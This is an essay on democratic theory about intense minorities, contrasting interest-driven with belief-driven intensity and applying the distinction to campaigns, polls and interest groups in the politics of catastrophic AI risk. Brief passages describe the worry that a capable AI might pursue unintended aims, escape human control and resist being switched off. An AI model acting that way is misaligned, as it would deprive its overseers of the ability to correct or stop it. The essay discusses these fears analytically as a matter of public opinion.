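# Belief-driven and interest-driven intensity in the politics of AI risk

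## Intense minorities and public opinion on AI risk

In democratic theory, *intensity* is how much a person cares about the outcome of a decision, not which side they take. An *intense minority* is a group of less than half the public whose members care far more about a decision than everyone else does. Farmers are often an intense minority on farm subsidies, as gun owners are on gun laws. Since about 2023, the politics of artificial intelligence has also had an intense minority, made up of people who think advanced AI may well kill everyone and therefore want governments to slow or stop its development. What a democracy owes these people depends partly on an old problem about counting votes and partly on what everyone else thinks about AI.

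### The problem of intensity

The American political scientist Robert Dahl set out the standard version of the intense-minority problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). He imagined a minority that strongly prefers one policy and a majority that slightly prefers the opposite policy. Under majority rule, the majority wins by the same margin no matter how badly the result hurts the minority.

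Suppose 1,000 voters must decide whether to build a dam. It would give 600 of them slightly cheaper water, worth £100 each. The reservoir would cover the homes of the other 400, leaving each of them £50,000 worse off even after compensation. The dam wins by 600 votes to 400, even though the winners gain £60,000 in total and the losers lose £20 million. Money is an imperfect measure here, since £100 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

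One person, one vote does not capture differences in how much voters care, because a ballot shows only which side a voter is on. If each voter's gain or loss is a number, positive for those who benefit and negative for those who suffer, majority rule compares how many numbers are positive with how many are negative, regardless of their size. A rule that weighted intensity would include the sizes, so that the outcome depended on how much people care as well as how many are on each side.

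The omission is partly deliberate. Equal votes reflect the idea that citizens have equal standing, and election officials have no way to measure how much anyone cares. If people who felt strongly got extra votes, everyone would have a reason to exaggerate. Dahl doubted that any constitutional rule could solve the problem.

Intensity nevertheless affects politics in other ways. People who care strongly about an issue turn out to vote, give money, lobby their representatives and sometimes choose a candidate on that issue alone. Much therefore depends on *salience*, meaning how high an issue ranks among the things a person votes or acts on. A politician can safely disappoint many people on an issue they will have forgotten by polling day. An intense minority's prospects thus depend both on which side the majority takes and on whether the majority cares enough to act.

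### The campaign against catastrophic AI risk

*Catastrophic AI risk* is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster, for example by escaping human control. The worry starts from the fact that companies train AI systems on large amounts of data instead of programming them line by line, and nobody can yet verify how a trained system will behave in every situation. A system more capable than its makers might pursue aims they never intended, and might resist being switched off. Some researchers consider this likely, others consider it remote, and many informed people think the scenario is confused.

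A few organisations campaign on AI risk. PauseAI, a volunteer network that began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds demonstrations and calls for an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until researchers know how to make them safe. ControlAI, a London non-profit, focuses on briefing legislators and asking them to support a binding ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, collected signatures in 2025 for a similar ban, to last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports building it.

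Some elected politicians now ask for much the same. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a proposal that would ban AI capable of surpassing human cognition and resisting attempts to shut it down, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The proposal would also halt work on "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator had set safety rules.

These demands have serious drawbacks. A halt would delay whatever benefits the next systems might bring, and a country that halted alone might fall behind one that did not. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that President Trump had resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. They also reported that leaders of some of the companies building the most advanced systems were themselves calling for a slowdown so that regulation could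 catch up.

### How widely the public shares the concern

The campaigners do more about AI risk than most people, but they are not obviously a minority in worrying about it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of American adults said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 11% were not concerned at all.

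The 73% figure does not show agreement with PauseAI's account of the danger. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. A person can fear for human survival because of what a terrorist or a hostile state might do with AI, without expecting the technology to escape human control. Still, a CBS News poll from mid-September, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

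The public clearly favours caution on AI policy. In a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was developing too quickly. About eight in ten adults in the same survey called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October, most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress was taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and they wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

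The parties differ more in strength of feeling than these majorities suggest. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans consider the risks of AI very serious. A majority of Republicans can think AI is moving too fast while fewer than a third consider the risks very serious.

Public support for what the campaigners want is harder to measure, because the answer depends heavily on the question. When Quinnipiac asked which of four options for the pace of AI development came closest to respondents' views, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down. CBS News found the same order of preference, with Americans wanting to slow AI development but not stop it.

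Surveys that ask people about a halt as a single proposal find much higher support. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven. Common Dreams reported that the firm Data for Progress found more than two-thirds of voters supported the Sanders–Casar proposal. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 82% of likely voters agreed that companies should delay building AI smarter than people until they have shown that they can control it.

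Part of the difference may come from who was asking, since the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition and the AI Policy Institute favours regulation. The question format probably matters more. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree, and respondents tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out. But someone whose first choice is to slow down may also honestly support a pause when the only visible alternative is to carry on as before. If so, the results are consistent, since around two-thirds of Americans would accept a pause but fewer than a third prefer it when a milder option is available.

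### How high AI ranks among voters' concerns

None of those figures measures intensity in the sense that matters for Dahl's problem, which is how much a person cares about the decision. The usual test is what the person would give up for it. "Very concerned" describes how worried a person feels, and respondents can say it without giving anything up. Opinion polls rarely include a trade-off. Quinnipiac came close by asking about independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favour. But many Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so they would not be sacrificing anything by accepting a slower pace.

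The AP-NORC survey also let respondents support several goals at once, although a legislature often has to choose between them. Ortutay and Sanders reported that roughly as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as wanted it to prioritise human control of AI, and that most also rated economic growth as highly important.

Questions about voting are more informative, because they make AI compete with other issues. AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, a few weeks before the midterm elections, which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gave the results:

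| Issue | Share naming it among the most important to their vote |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| Cost of living | 84% |
| Health care | 69% |
| The Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

Thirty-five percent is a respectable figure for an issue that hardly featured in elections a few years earlier, but it overstates how strongly the public shares the campaigners' concern about extinction. Respondents could name several issues, so a person for whom AI came fifth counts the same as one for whom it came first. They could also have named "artificial intelligence" because they were worried about jobs or electricity bills, which have nothing to do with extinction.

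When pollsters allow only one answer, AI largely disappears from the results. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that finished the day before the election, 48% said the cost of living would decide their vote, 26% said democratic norms and 13% said immigration (Lange, 2026, *Factbox-Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections*), which leaves 13% for all other answers combined. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*).

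Data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, did better as an election issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that they were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most important one. But opposition to a large building nearby is a poor guide to how many people fear that AI threatens humanity's survival.

The percentages fall as the survey questions become more demanding. Nearly three-quarters of Americans are concerned about AI and human survival, about a third count AI in any form among their most important voting issues, and at most a small fraction put it first. These figures come from separate surveys with different samples, so they can't show how far the 38% who are very concerned overlap with the 35% who count AI as a voting issue. Even so, it is fairly clear that concern about AI is widespread but, for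 most people, shallow.

Even a voter who did put AI first would have had trouble choosing a party on that basis. Labow reported that 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% said neither could be trusted. When the parties do not differ visibly on an issue, politicians learn little from election results about voters' views on it, so the people who lobby between elections gain influence.

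### How the AI case differs from Dahl's

In Dahl's case, the majority slightly prefers the dam, so a government that sides with the people on the valley floor overrules the larger group. On AI risk, by contrast, most of the public already leans towards the minority's view on the general direction of policy, favouring a slower pace, safety standards and human control. A government that moved some distance towards the campaigners would be following majority opinion, as far as polls can show it.

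The disagreement is largely about how much priority AI risk should get and how much to give up to reduce it. A member of PauseAI and a typical respondent to the Quinnipiac poll may both say that AI threatens human survival and that companies should slow down. But the PauseAI member would accept large economic losses to prevent the danger and would put it ahead of inflation, health care and war, while the poll respondent would like the government to deal with it as one of many issues.

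Dahl's problem returns when the decision concerns a specific measure with serious drawbacks. Seven in ten Quinnipiac respondents did not choose to stop development, even temporarily. A halt that visibly raised prices or let Chinese companies take the lead might well turn a mildly sympathetic majority into a mildly opposed one. Campaigners would then be asking to prevail over the majority because they care more. The polls don't show how often this would happen, because few mention the drawbacks.

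If it did happen, the campaigners' claim would differ from that of the people on the valley floor. Those residents have *interest-driven intensity*, meaning that they care more because they have a larger stake. Their lives will in fact go much worse if the dam goes ahead. The voters who want cheaper water can accept every fact in the residents' case and still vote against them.

In a second version of the story, the reservoir would flood nobody's home, but 400 of the 1,000 voters are convinced that the dam will burst and drown the whole town, including the 600 who voted for it. The other 600 have looked at the same dam and think it is sound. The 400 may be as desperate as the residents were in the first version, and they lose by the same margin. But their intensity comes from a different factual belief, and the stakes could be the same for everyone. This is *belief-driven intensity*, and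 much of the campaign against catastrophic AI risk appears to rest on it, since human extinction would also kill the people who dismissed the danger.

The two groups of 400 look the same in a vote count and in a measure of how strongly people feel. But the residents are asking their neighbours to recognise an undisputed loss, while the other group is asking its neighbours to act on a prediction that most of them reject. If a democracy should sometimes give extra weight to people who care more, does it matter why they care?

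## How interests and beliefs each produce intensity

Whether it matters why people care depends on what *intensity* means, and the word is ambiguous. Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor wrote an article about its ambiguities in 1969, and writers still use it in different ways. Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, defines it as how much a voter cares about one policy relative to other political considerations. By this definition, a person with mild views about a dam and no views about anything else counts as intense about the dam. Usher (1987), in *Intensity of Preference Under Representative Government*, points out that minorities can also win by organising to act as though they cared intensely, so the intensity people display may differ from the intensity they feel.

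Dahl's problem concerns strength of preference, which is how much better a person thinks one policy is than the other. People can often compare these differences without putting numbers on them, and *Intensinist Social Welfare and Ordinal Intensity-Efficient Allocations* (2020) develops a method of collective choice that needs only rankings of such differences. But numbers make it much easier to see where the strength of a preference comes from.

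### A formula for strength of preference

Suppose a voter is comparing policy A with policy B and is unsure of some facts that affect how each would turn out. Each way the facts might be is a *state of the world*. The usual advice, which *Decision Theory* gives in plain words, is to judge how probable each state is and pick the option with the greatest expected benefit. The strength of the voter's preference is then the size of that expected advantage:

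**Strength of preference for A over B = Σ p(s) × [u(A, s) − u(B, s)]**

Here p(s) is the voter's *credence* in state s, the probability she gives to it, and u(A, s) is how well her life goes under policy A if s is the true state. Σ means that she adds up the results for all the states. A positive total means she prefers A, and a negative total means she prefers B. Her intensity is the size of the total, whatever its sign. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, writes the value of a single option as a sum of this form, and subtracting B's sum from A's gives the formula. The states must be facts that the vote cannot change, such as "the concrete is flawed". "The dam bursts" does not qualify, because a dam can burst only if it is built.

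In the formula, the difference in brackets represents a person's interests, or how much the choice of policy matters to her life in each state. Her *stake* is that difference in the true state. The credences represent her beliefs. A minority's extra intensity is interest-driven to the extent that it would remain if both sides had the same credences, and belief-driven to the extent that it would remain if the decision made the same difference to everyone's life. The political theorist Peter Jones made a similar distinction between conflicts over wants and conflicts over beliefs in *Intense Preferences, Strong Beliefs and Democratic Decision-Making* (1988).

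In the first version of the dam story, everyone knows what the reservoir will do, so there is only one possible outcome and the strength of each resident's opposition is the £50,000 loss. In the second version, every voter saves £100 on water, but if the concrete is flawed, the dam will burst and each voter will suffer a loss worth, say, £1 million. The 400 fearful voters think there is a 5% chance that it is flawed, so the dam is worth £100 − £50,000 = −£49,900 to each of them. The other 600 put the chance at 1 in 100,000, so the dam is worth £100 − £10 = £90 to each of them. The fearful voters oppose the dam almost as strongly as the residents did, although they have no more to lose than the other voters.

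Interest-driven intensity can arise over minor matters. In *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, Kendall and Carey (1968) imagined two couples deciding what to do after dinner. Three of them don't much care, but Mr Smith is too tired to concentrate on bridge. He has a larger stake in a quiet evening than the others do, and the four don't disagree about any facts.

An observer who knows only how strongly someone prefers a policy cannot tell how much of that intensity comes from beliefs and how much from interests, because the formula multiplies credences by differences in outcome. Tsakas proves a general version of this. If a person's credence in a state rises, and the importance of everything that happens to her in that state falls in proportion, all her choices stay the same. In his example, a woman's husband has a paralysing illness and may recover. She is indifferent about buying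 insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money matters equally to her either way, she must think there is a 10% chance that he will stay paralysed. But if money is worth nine times as much to her if he recovers, because they can spend it together, the same indifference implies a credence of 50%.

Politicians have the same difficulty. In Hill's model, candidates cannot observe how much voters care, so voters show it by giving up money or time, for example by donating or going to rallies. An intense voter in the model is one who gains more from getting her way, and a candidate who learned how much she gains would still not know whether the gain came from a large stake or an unusual belief.

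### Why the distinction is not about selfishness

Both interest-driven and belief-driven people may be acting for themselves or for others. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone expects to die too. Given her beliefs, stopping AI is as much in her own interest as stopping the reservoir is in the interest of a resident whose house it would cover, and she may well be thinking mainly of herself. A resident may be fighting the reservoir largely for the sake of elderly neighbours who would find it hard to move.

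Interest-driven and belief-driven intensity differ in why the minority cares more than the majority. Asking one person about her motives will not reveal this, because someone who lives below a dam and someone who fears AI may both honestly answer, "I don't want to die." One also has to ask why other people care less. They may live on higher ground, which is a difference in stakes, or they may live in the same valley and think the dam is sound, which is a difference in beliefs.

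### Three tests

Behaviour doesn't reveal the source of intensity, so an analyst can instead imagine changing one thing about the minority and ask whether its members would still care more than the majority. Three such tests are useful, although each can give the wrong answer.

Suppose the minority adopted the majority's credences and nothing else changed. The residents would oppose the reservoir as much as before, because they already agree with the majority about the facts. The voters who fear a burst would switch from strong opposition to mild support. The test separates the two groups only if the minority adopts the majority's credences, because some other reassuring belief, such as that the water would stop short of their homes, would make the residents relax too.

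The test gives the wrong result when a person's stake has produced the belief. An engineer whose job depends on the dam may have convinced himself that it is safe. If he changed his mind, he might become much less enthusiastic, which would make his intensity look belief-driven even though his job explains it. It is hard to tell how common such cases are. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, argues that studies of self-serving beliefs have the same problem as the insurance example. Their participants have a stake in the answer, so some of what looks like wishful thinking may be an error in measuring their beliefs.

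One test for interest-driven intensity is to remove the stake. If the residents already had equally good homes elsewhere, most of them would stop caring about the reservoir. But moving the fearful voters to a town on a hill would calm many of them too, so removing the stake would classify both groups as interest-driven. The test works better if one makes the minority's stake equal to the majority's. When everyone would drown together, the stakes are already equal, and the difference in intensity remains. For human extinction, removing the stake is impossible because there is nowhere to move people to.

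**Offer compensation.** Willingness to take money mostly shows whether money can replace what a person might lose. Each fearful voter should accept about £49,900 in advance to live below the dam, even though the money would be no use to them if they died, much as some workers accept higher pay for dangerous jobs. But a resident whose family has farmed the valley for two centuries might refuse to sell at any price.

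The offer does look different to the 600 who have to pay, because they recognise the residents' loss but don't expect the dam to burst. An independent inspection of the concrete would be a more informative offer. It might satisfy the fearful voters if they trusted the inspector, but it would do nothing for the residents.

### Other reasons for caring strongly

Two people with the same stake and the same credences can still differ in how much they care, most obviously because one is more concerned for others. The Victorian Web's *The Traditional Interpretation* quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that a person who harms himself may affect those close to him "both through their sympathies and their interests". The formula covers only interests. Including sympathies would mean adding other people's gains and losses, each multiplied by how much the voter cares about that person. A volunteer from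 another county who campaigns for the residents has no home at risk and no unusual beliefs, so her intensity is neither interest-driven nor belief-driven. Concern for others can make a big difference when the subject is extinction. Two people may both put the risk at 2%, yet one may care far more because she also counts the generations who would never be born.

*Moral conviction* is another source of intensity. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, use the term for attitudes that people see as grounded in a fundamental distinction between right and wrong. In the formula, such a conviction would add the same amount in every state, because the objection does not depend on how things turn out. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, shows how researchers can look for it. It asked respondents whether they agreed that machines should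 never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. The researchers designed these questions to exclude opposition based on consequences, such as how well the weapons protect civilians or whether they make escalation more likely. If the weapons proved more accurate than soldiers, people who oppose them because they might hit civilians should soften, but people who think no machine should decide to kill would have no reason to.

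Some evidence supports distinguishing moral conviction from beliefs about harm. In *Attitude moralization*, Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt reviewed two experiments and a field study and concluded that perceiving harm in an issue probably does not cause people to see it as moral. In an argument, however, the two can be hard to tell apart. Skitka and colleagues found that people experience their moral convictions as objectively true, and that authorities and peers have comparatively little influence on those convictions. Someone with an unusual factual belief may be just as sure of it and just as unmoved by experts who disagree.

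Group identity can produce intensity even when a person has no settled view of the policy. Hill notes that "identity" could replace "policy" throughout his model, so that voters make sacrifices to show how much they value seeing their group represented. Such a supporter may repeat the movement's factual claims mainly to show loyalty. If she stopped caring after her party changed sides, that would be a clue that her intensity came from group identity.

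### Preferences about what other people get

Finally, belief-driven intensity is different from what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called an *external preference*. According to the entry *Preference* in The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy, a personal preference is about what I do or get, while an external preference is about what other people do or get. Dworkin thought that a government trying to satisfy as many preferences as possible should ignore the external ones, so it should count my wish to be rich but not my wish that you be poor.

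Dworkin defended this view in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981) with the example of a woman called Sarah. Everyone's preferences count equally, but many people love Sarah and want hers to count double. If the government tries to satisfy that wish along with people's other preferences, Sarah ends up with more than her share, just as if the constitution had favoured her from the start. A utilitarian might reply that the government is only taking account of these people's disappointment, not endorsing their view of Sarah. Dworkin answered that the case for satisfying preferences rests on the principle that everyone's count equally, so a government that accepts the principle cannot also work to fulfil a wish that contradicts it. He thought this was plainest with a Nazi's wish that Jews should have less.

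Dworkin's argument gives no reason to ignore the voter who wants to stop the dam, although his rule seems to exclude much belief-driven intensity like hers. She wants her neighbours to go without cheaper water, and a campaigner who wants to halt AI wants companies to stop doing something, but neither thinks that other people's interests should count for less. The voter wants to keep her neighbours and herself from drowning. A democracy that gave her intensity less weight would have to justify doing so on other grounds.

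According to the dictionary, critics doubt whether anyone can draw a clear line between the two kinds of preference, and wishes of this sort show why. In a passage quoted by michaelgheller in *Ronald Dworkin, Impersonal-Personal Preferences for Equality of Welfare*, Dworkin himself described "impersonal" preferences, which are not about anyone's share, such as wanting scientific knowledge to advance. Wanting humanity to continue long after one's death would be similar.

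### Hard cases

A homeowner beside a nuclear plant usually has both kinds of intensity. Suppose an accident would cost her £1 million and a customer fifty miles away £10,000. Most people, including the customer, put the chance of an accident at 1 in 1,000, but she puts it at 1 in 100. Her expected loss is therefore £10,000, while the customer's is £10. If she accepted the majority's estimate, her expected loss would be £1,000, which is still 100 times the customer's because she has more at stake. Her belief makes it another 10 times larger. Because the two effects multiply, there is no unique way to split the £10,000 into a part due to interest and a part due to belief. But her neighbours can recognise an expected loss of £1,000 without changing their minds about the reactor.

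A parent might refuse a vaccine because she thinks it causes lasting harm, which her doctors deny. Other parents love their children as much and face the same decision, so her belief explains why she cares more about it than they do, even though she is acting entirely for her child's sake. If doctors had confirmed that her child had a severe allergy to the vaccine, her intensity would be interest-driven, or more precisely driven by her concern for a child with an unusual stake. If she objected to compulsory vaccination however safe the vaccine was, her intensity would come from moral conviction.

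Opposition to abortion is mostly of this last kind. Opponents and defenders can agree on every fact about how an embryo develops and still disagree about whether ending its life wrongs anyone. An opponent's view that the foetus is a person is a moral belief, while belief-driven intensity involves factual ones. If she also relies on a disputed medical claim, such as one about when a foetus can feel pain, that part of her intensity is belief-driven.

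The hardest of these cases is a patient with a fatal illness who opposes a halt to AI development because she hopes AI will find a cure. A healthy voter may think a cure equally likely but care much less, since his life does not depend on it. To that extent, the patient's intensity is interest-driven. But her illness may also have made her more optimistic than the evidence warrants, and we cannot tell from her choices alone whether it has.

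Tsakas proposes a way to measure such a belief separately. Suppose the paralysed man enters a trial that gives him a 50% chance of receiving a promising drug and a 50% chance of a placebo. The researcher asks his wife to bet on which he received, first assuming that he recovers and then assuming that he doesn't. Given either outcome, she does not care which treatment he had, so her feelings about his health no longer distort the bets. Suppose her bets imply an 80% chance that he had the drug if he recovers and a 40% chance if he doesn't. These answers fit the 50% chance of getting the drug only if she thinks his overall chance of recovery is 25%. She must therefore believe that he has a 10% chance of recovering without the drug.

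A researcher could use a similar method to estimate how likely the patient thinks a cure is. The method would be much harder to use on beliefs about extinction, because some of the bets would pay out only after everyone was dead.

### Whether every interest depends on a belief

A sceptic might object that the distinction is artificial, because people need beliefs to know what their interests are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks, whose preference depends on whether she wants to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. To choose the wood for a fire, she also has to believe that wood burns. Similarly, the residents oppose the reservoir only because they believe it will cover their homes.

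This is true, but it does not undermine the distinction. The 600 also believe that the reservoir will cover those homes, and a belief that both sides hold cannot explain why one side cares more. Everyone's intensity depends on both beliefs and interests, while the *difference* in intensity may come mainly from one of them. How clear the distinction is depends on whether people dispute the facts and whether they share the stake:

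| | The minority has more at stake | Everyone has the same stake |
|---|---|---|
| **Both sides agree on the facts** | Interest-driven: residents whose homes the reservoir will cover | Neither kind; any difference comes from values or identity |
| **The two sides dispute the facts** | Mixed: the homeowner beside the nuclear plant | Belief-driven: voters who expect the dam to burst |

The distinction between interest-driven and belief-driven intensity is a matter of degree, and many real disputes involve both. Farmers may be certain that a trade agreement will ruin them while most economists expect them to adapt. Everyone agrees that the farmers have more at stake than city dwellers, but the two sides dispute how much more. The distinction matters most when the facts are contested and the stake is shared, because the majority then has no reason of its own to think that the minority has more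 to lose.

The two kinds of intensity also respond differently to new evidence. If engineers found a crack in the dam and everyone accepted the finding, the 600 would become as alarmed as the 400. But if a survey confirmed which homes the reservoir will cover, the people living in them would still care more than everyone else.

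## Who cares intensely about AI, and why

Several groups care much more than most people about what governments do with AI. They include people who live near data centres, people who own shares in AI companies and people who expect AI to kill everyone. Almost all these groups have both a stake and some disputed belief, so the last column of the table gives only the likelier reason each cares more than the public does.

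| Group | Stake that most people lack | Disputed belief | Main source of intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of data centres | Land, noise, water, perhaps electricity bills | The building will raise local bills | Interest |
| Workers who fear replacement | Their wages and careers | AI will soon be able to do their jobs | Mostly interest |
| Artists and authors | Income from their work and control over it | AI output will displace theirs | Interest and moral conviction |
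| AI companies and investors | Profits and share prices | AI will be as useful as they expect | Interest |
| Campaigners for a pause | Little, apart from jobs in the movement | AI may well kill everyone | Belief |
| Staff who resign over extinction risk | Little, and resigning may cost them money | AI may well kill everyone | Belief |
| People who fear delay | Little, unless they are ill or invest in AI | AI will soon save many lives or make everyone much richer | Belief |

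### Groups with a stake of their own

Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 local ballot measures about data centres in ten American states in the November 2026 elections. Supporters of restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters overturned four rezonings with about 80% of the vote, although the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier.

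Opposition to data centres rises as the proposed site gets closer to home, which is good evidence of interest-driven intensity. Lundry reports a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. Voters' beliefs about what data centres do presumably stayed the same across the questions, so most of the increase must come from having more at stake.

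Opposition to data centres also crosses party lines, as one would expect if people objected because they lived nearby. In the CBS News exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data centre in their community, including 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans.

A disputed belief may still explain part of the opposition. In a University of Houston poll that Lundry cites, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. The actual effect depends on how the utility divides its costs among customers, and a voter who wrongly expects an increase has less at stake than she thinks. Some opponents also aren't thinking mainly of themselves. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had become more concerned over the past year about AI's effects on the environment.

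The landslides also make the average voter seem to care more than she does. The polling firm TrueDot.ai, in a survey that OpenAI paid for, asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33% said yes. Just 3% of the whole sample called data centres their most important issue. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a local data centre and still voted for Republican candidates. Even so, PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard-line positions against data centres. Most likely, a large majority mildly dislikes data centres, while a much smaller number of people near each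 site care a great deal.

Workers who fear replacement are harder to classify. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. A translator and a plumber may agree about how fast AI is improving, but the translator worries more because AI threatens her job more, which is an interest-driven difference. If two translators have similar jobs and savings, and only one expects AI to replace her, her extra worry is belief-driven. The 27% figure combines both kinds of worry and does not show what these workers want governments to do.

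Artists and authors have a stake that courts can sometimes put a price on. In 2025, Anthropic, a leading AI company, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors' willingness to settle suggests that money could resolve at least part of their complaint. Other artists think it is wrong for a company to train AI on their work without permission, however much it pays afterwards, so their intensity comes partly from moral conviction.

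AI companies and their investors have the largest financial stake. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A long halt to development could wipe out much of those shares' value. But the companies themselves have at times warned that AI could threaten humanity. According to Fortune, sceptics see these warnings as a way to make the products seem all-powerful. The warnings may also be sincere, since an investor who expects AI to be extremely powerful has reason both to buy shares and to be afraid.

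### Worry about oneself and worry about society

People can have a stake in AI without thinking about it. *Study Report*, by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, surveyed 403 Americans in October 2025. It found that 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. While 43% were more worried for society than for themselves, only 2.4% were more worried for themselves.

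These figures make it risky to assume that a person who wants AI regulated is protecting her own income. They do not show that most people are unselfish, because someone who expects AI to put one worker in ten out of work can be fairly relaxed about her own prospects and still think that society will suffer.

Personal circumstances also did little to predict who worries about AI. Travis M. found that age, income, class, education, politics and several other traits together explained only 8% of the variation in how concerned people were across 16 possible harms. He did not include occupation, which would have been a more direct measure of what people stand to lose.

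Political scientists have often found that self-interest predicts policy views less well than one might expect, except where the personal cost is large and obvious. In 1989, for example, Donald Green and Ann Gerken found that smokers were much more hostile than non-smokers to smoking restrictions and cigarette taxes. A data centre at the end of the road is a similarly obvious cost, but the effect of AI on a typical worker's wages in ten years' time is not.

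Most of the studies that Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia reviewed in *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024) found that people at higher risk of losing their jobs to technology were more supportive of redistribution, as self-interest would predict. The experiments they reviewed gave this prediction much less support. In one, Zhang told people about the risks of automation, which changed their beliefs about those risks but not their policy views. In another, Gallego and colleagues found that giving people in Spain such information did not increase their support for compensating workers, but did increase their support for slowing technological change.

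Haslberger and colleagues then ran their own experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. All did three writing and reading tasks. The researchers encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. Those who used it became no more afraid for their own jobs, and they were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. But they were more supportive of government retraining programmes and placed themselves further to the left.

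The researchers attribute this to *sociotropic* motives, meaning concern for society as a whole. On this account, these people expected to benefit from AI themselves and wanted the government to help those who would not. This is plausible, but the researchers did not preregister that prediction and inferred the motive from the pattern of answers. The increase in support for retraining also came entirely from men.

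So a worker's support for AI regulation may come from concern for other workers, which is neither interest-driven nor belief-driven.

### Groups moved by a belief

Campaigners for a pause have no obvious stake beyond the one everyone shares. Many are volunteers, so money is unlikely to be their motive. But some are paid staff whose jobs depend on donors who share their fears, and a movement also gives its members friends and a sense of purpose. A few may have ordinary beliefs about the risk but care more than most people about future generations.

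Resignations give better evidence of motive because they can be expensive. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

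Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt", and the shares he gave up by leaving Anthropic early partly support his denial. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been there for four months and that employees receive their first shares after six. Mills noted that researchers who had resigned from Google over safety did so after years of work, and presumably after receiving their shares.

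However, Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. He could profit from his warning if talk of all-powerful AI drives up the value of AI companies, though he would probably lose money if the warning led to a pause. His posts also reached more than 100 million people, and some people value that kind of attention highly. The simplest explanation is still that he meant what he said, although whether his sacrifice makes the belief more likely to be true is a separate question.

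Other people with the same belief have stayed. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on *alignment*, or getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct, that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Stanciuc describes the situation as a trap in which nobody thinks they can stop alone, because someone less worried would take the lead.

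How intensely a person cares about a decision depends on what she thinks it would change, as well as on how dangerous she thinks AI is. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 10%. She thinks a halt by her own company would reduce it to 9.9%, because rivals would carry on, while an international treaty would reduce it to 2%. She could campaign passionately for the treaty and go to work as usual the next morning. This would look hypocritical to someone who assumed that a halt by one company would make her much safer. Similar reasoning could explain why Hubinger stays, which a cynic would attribute to money.

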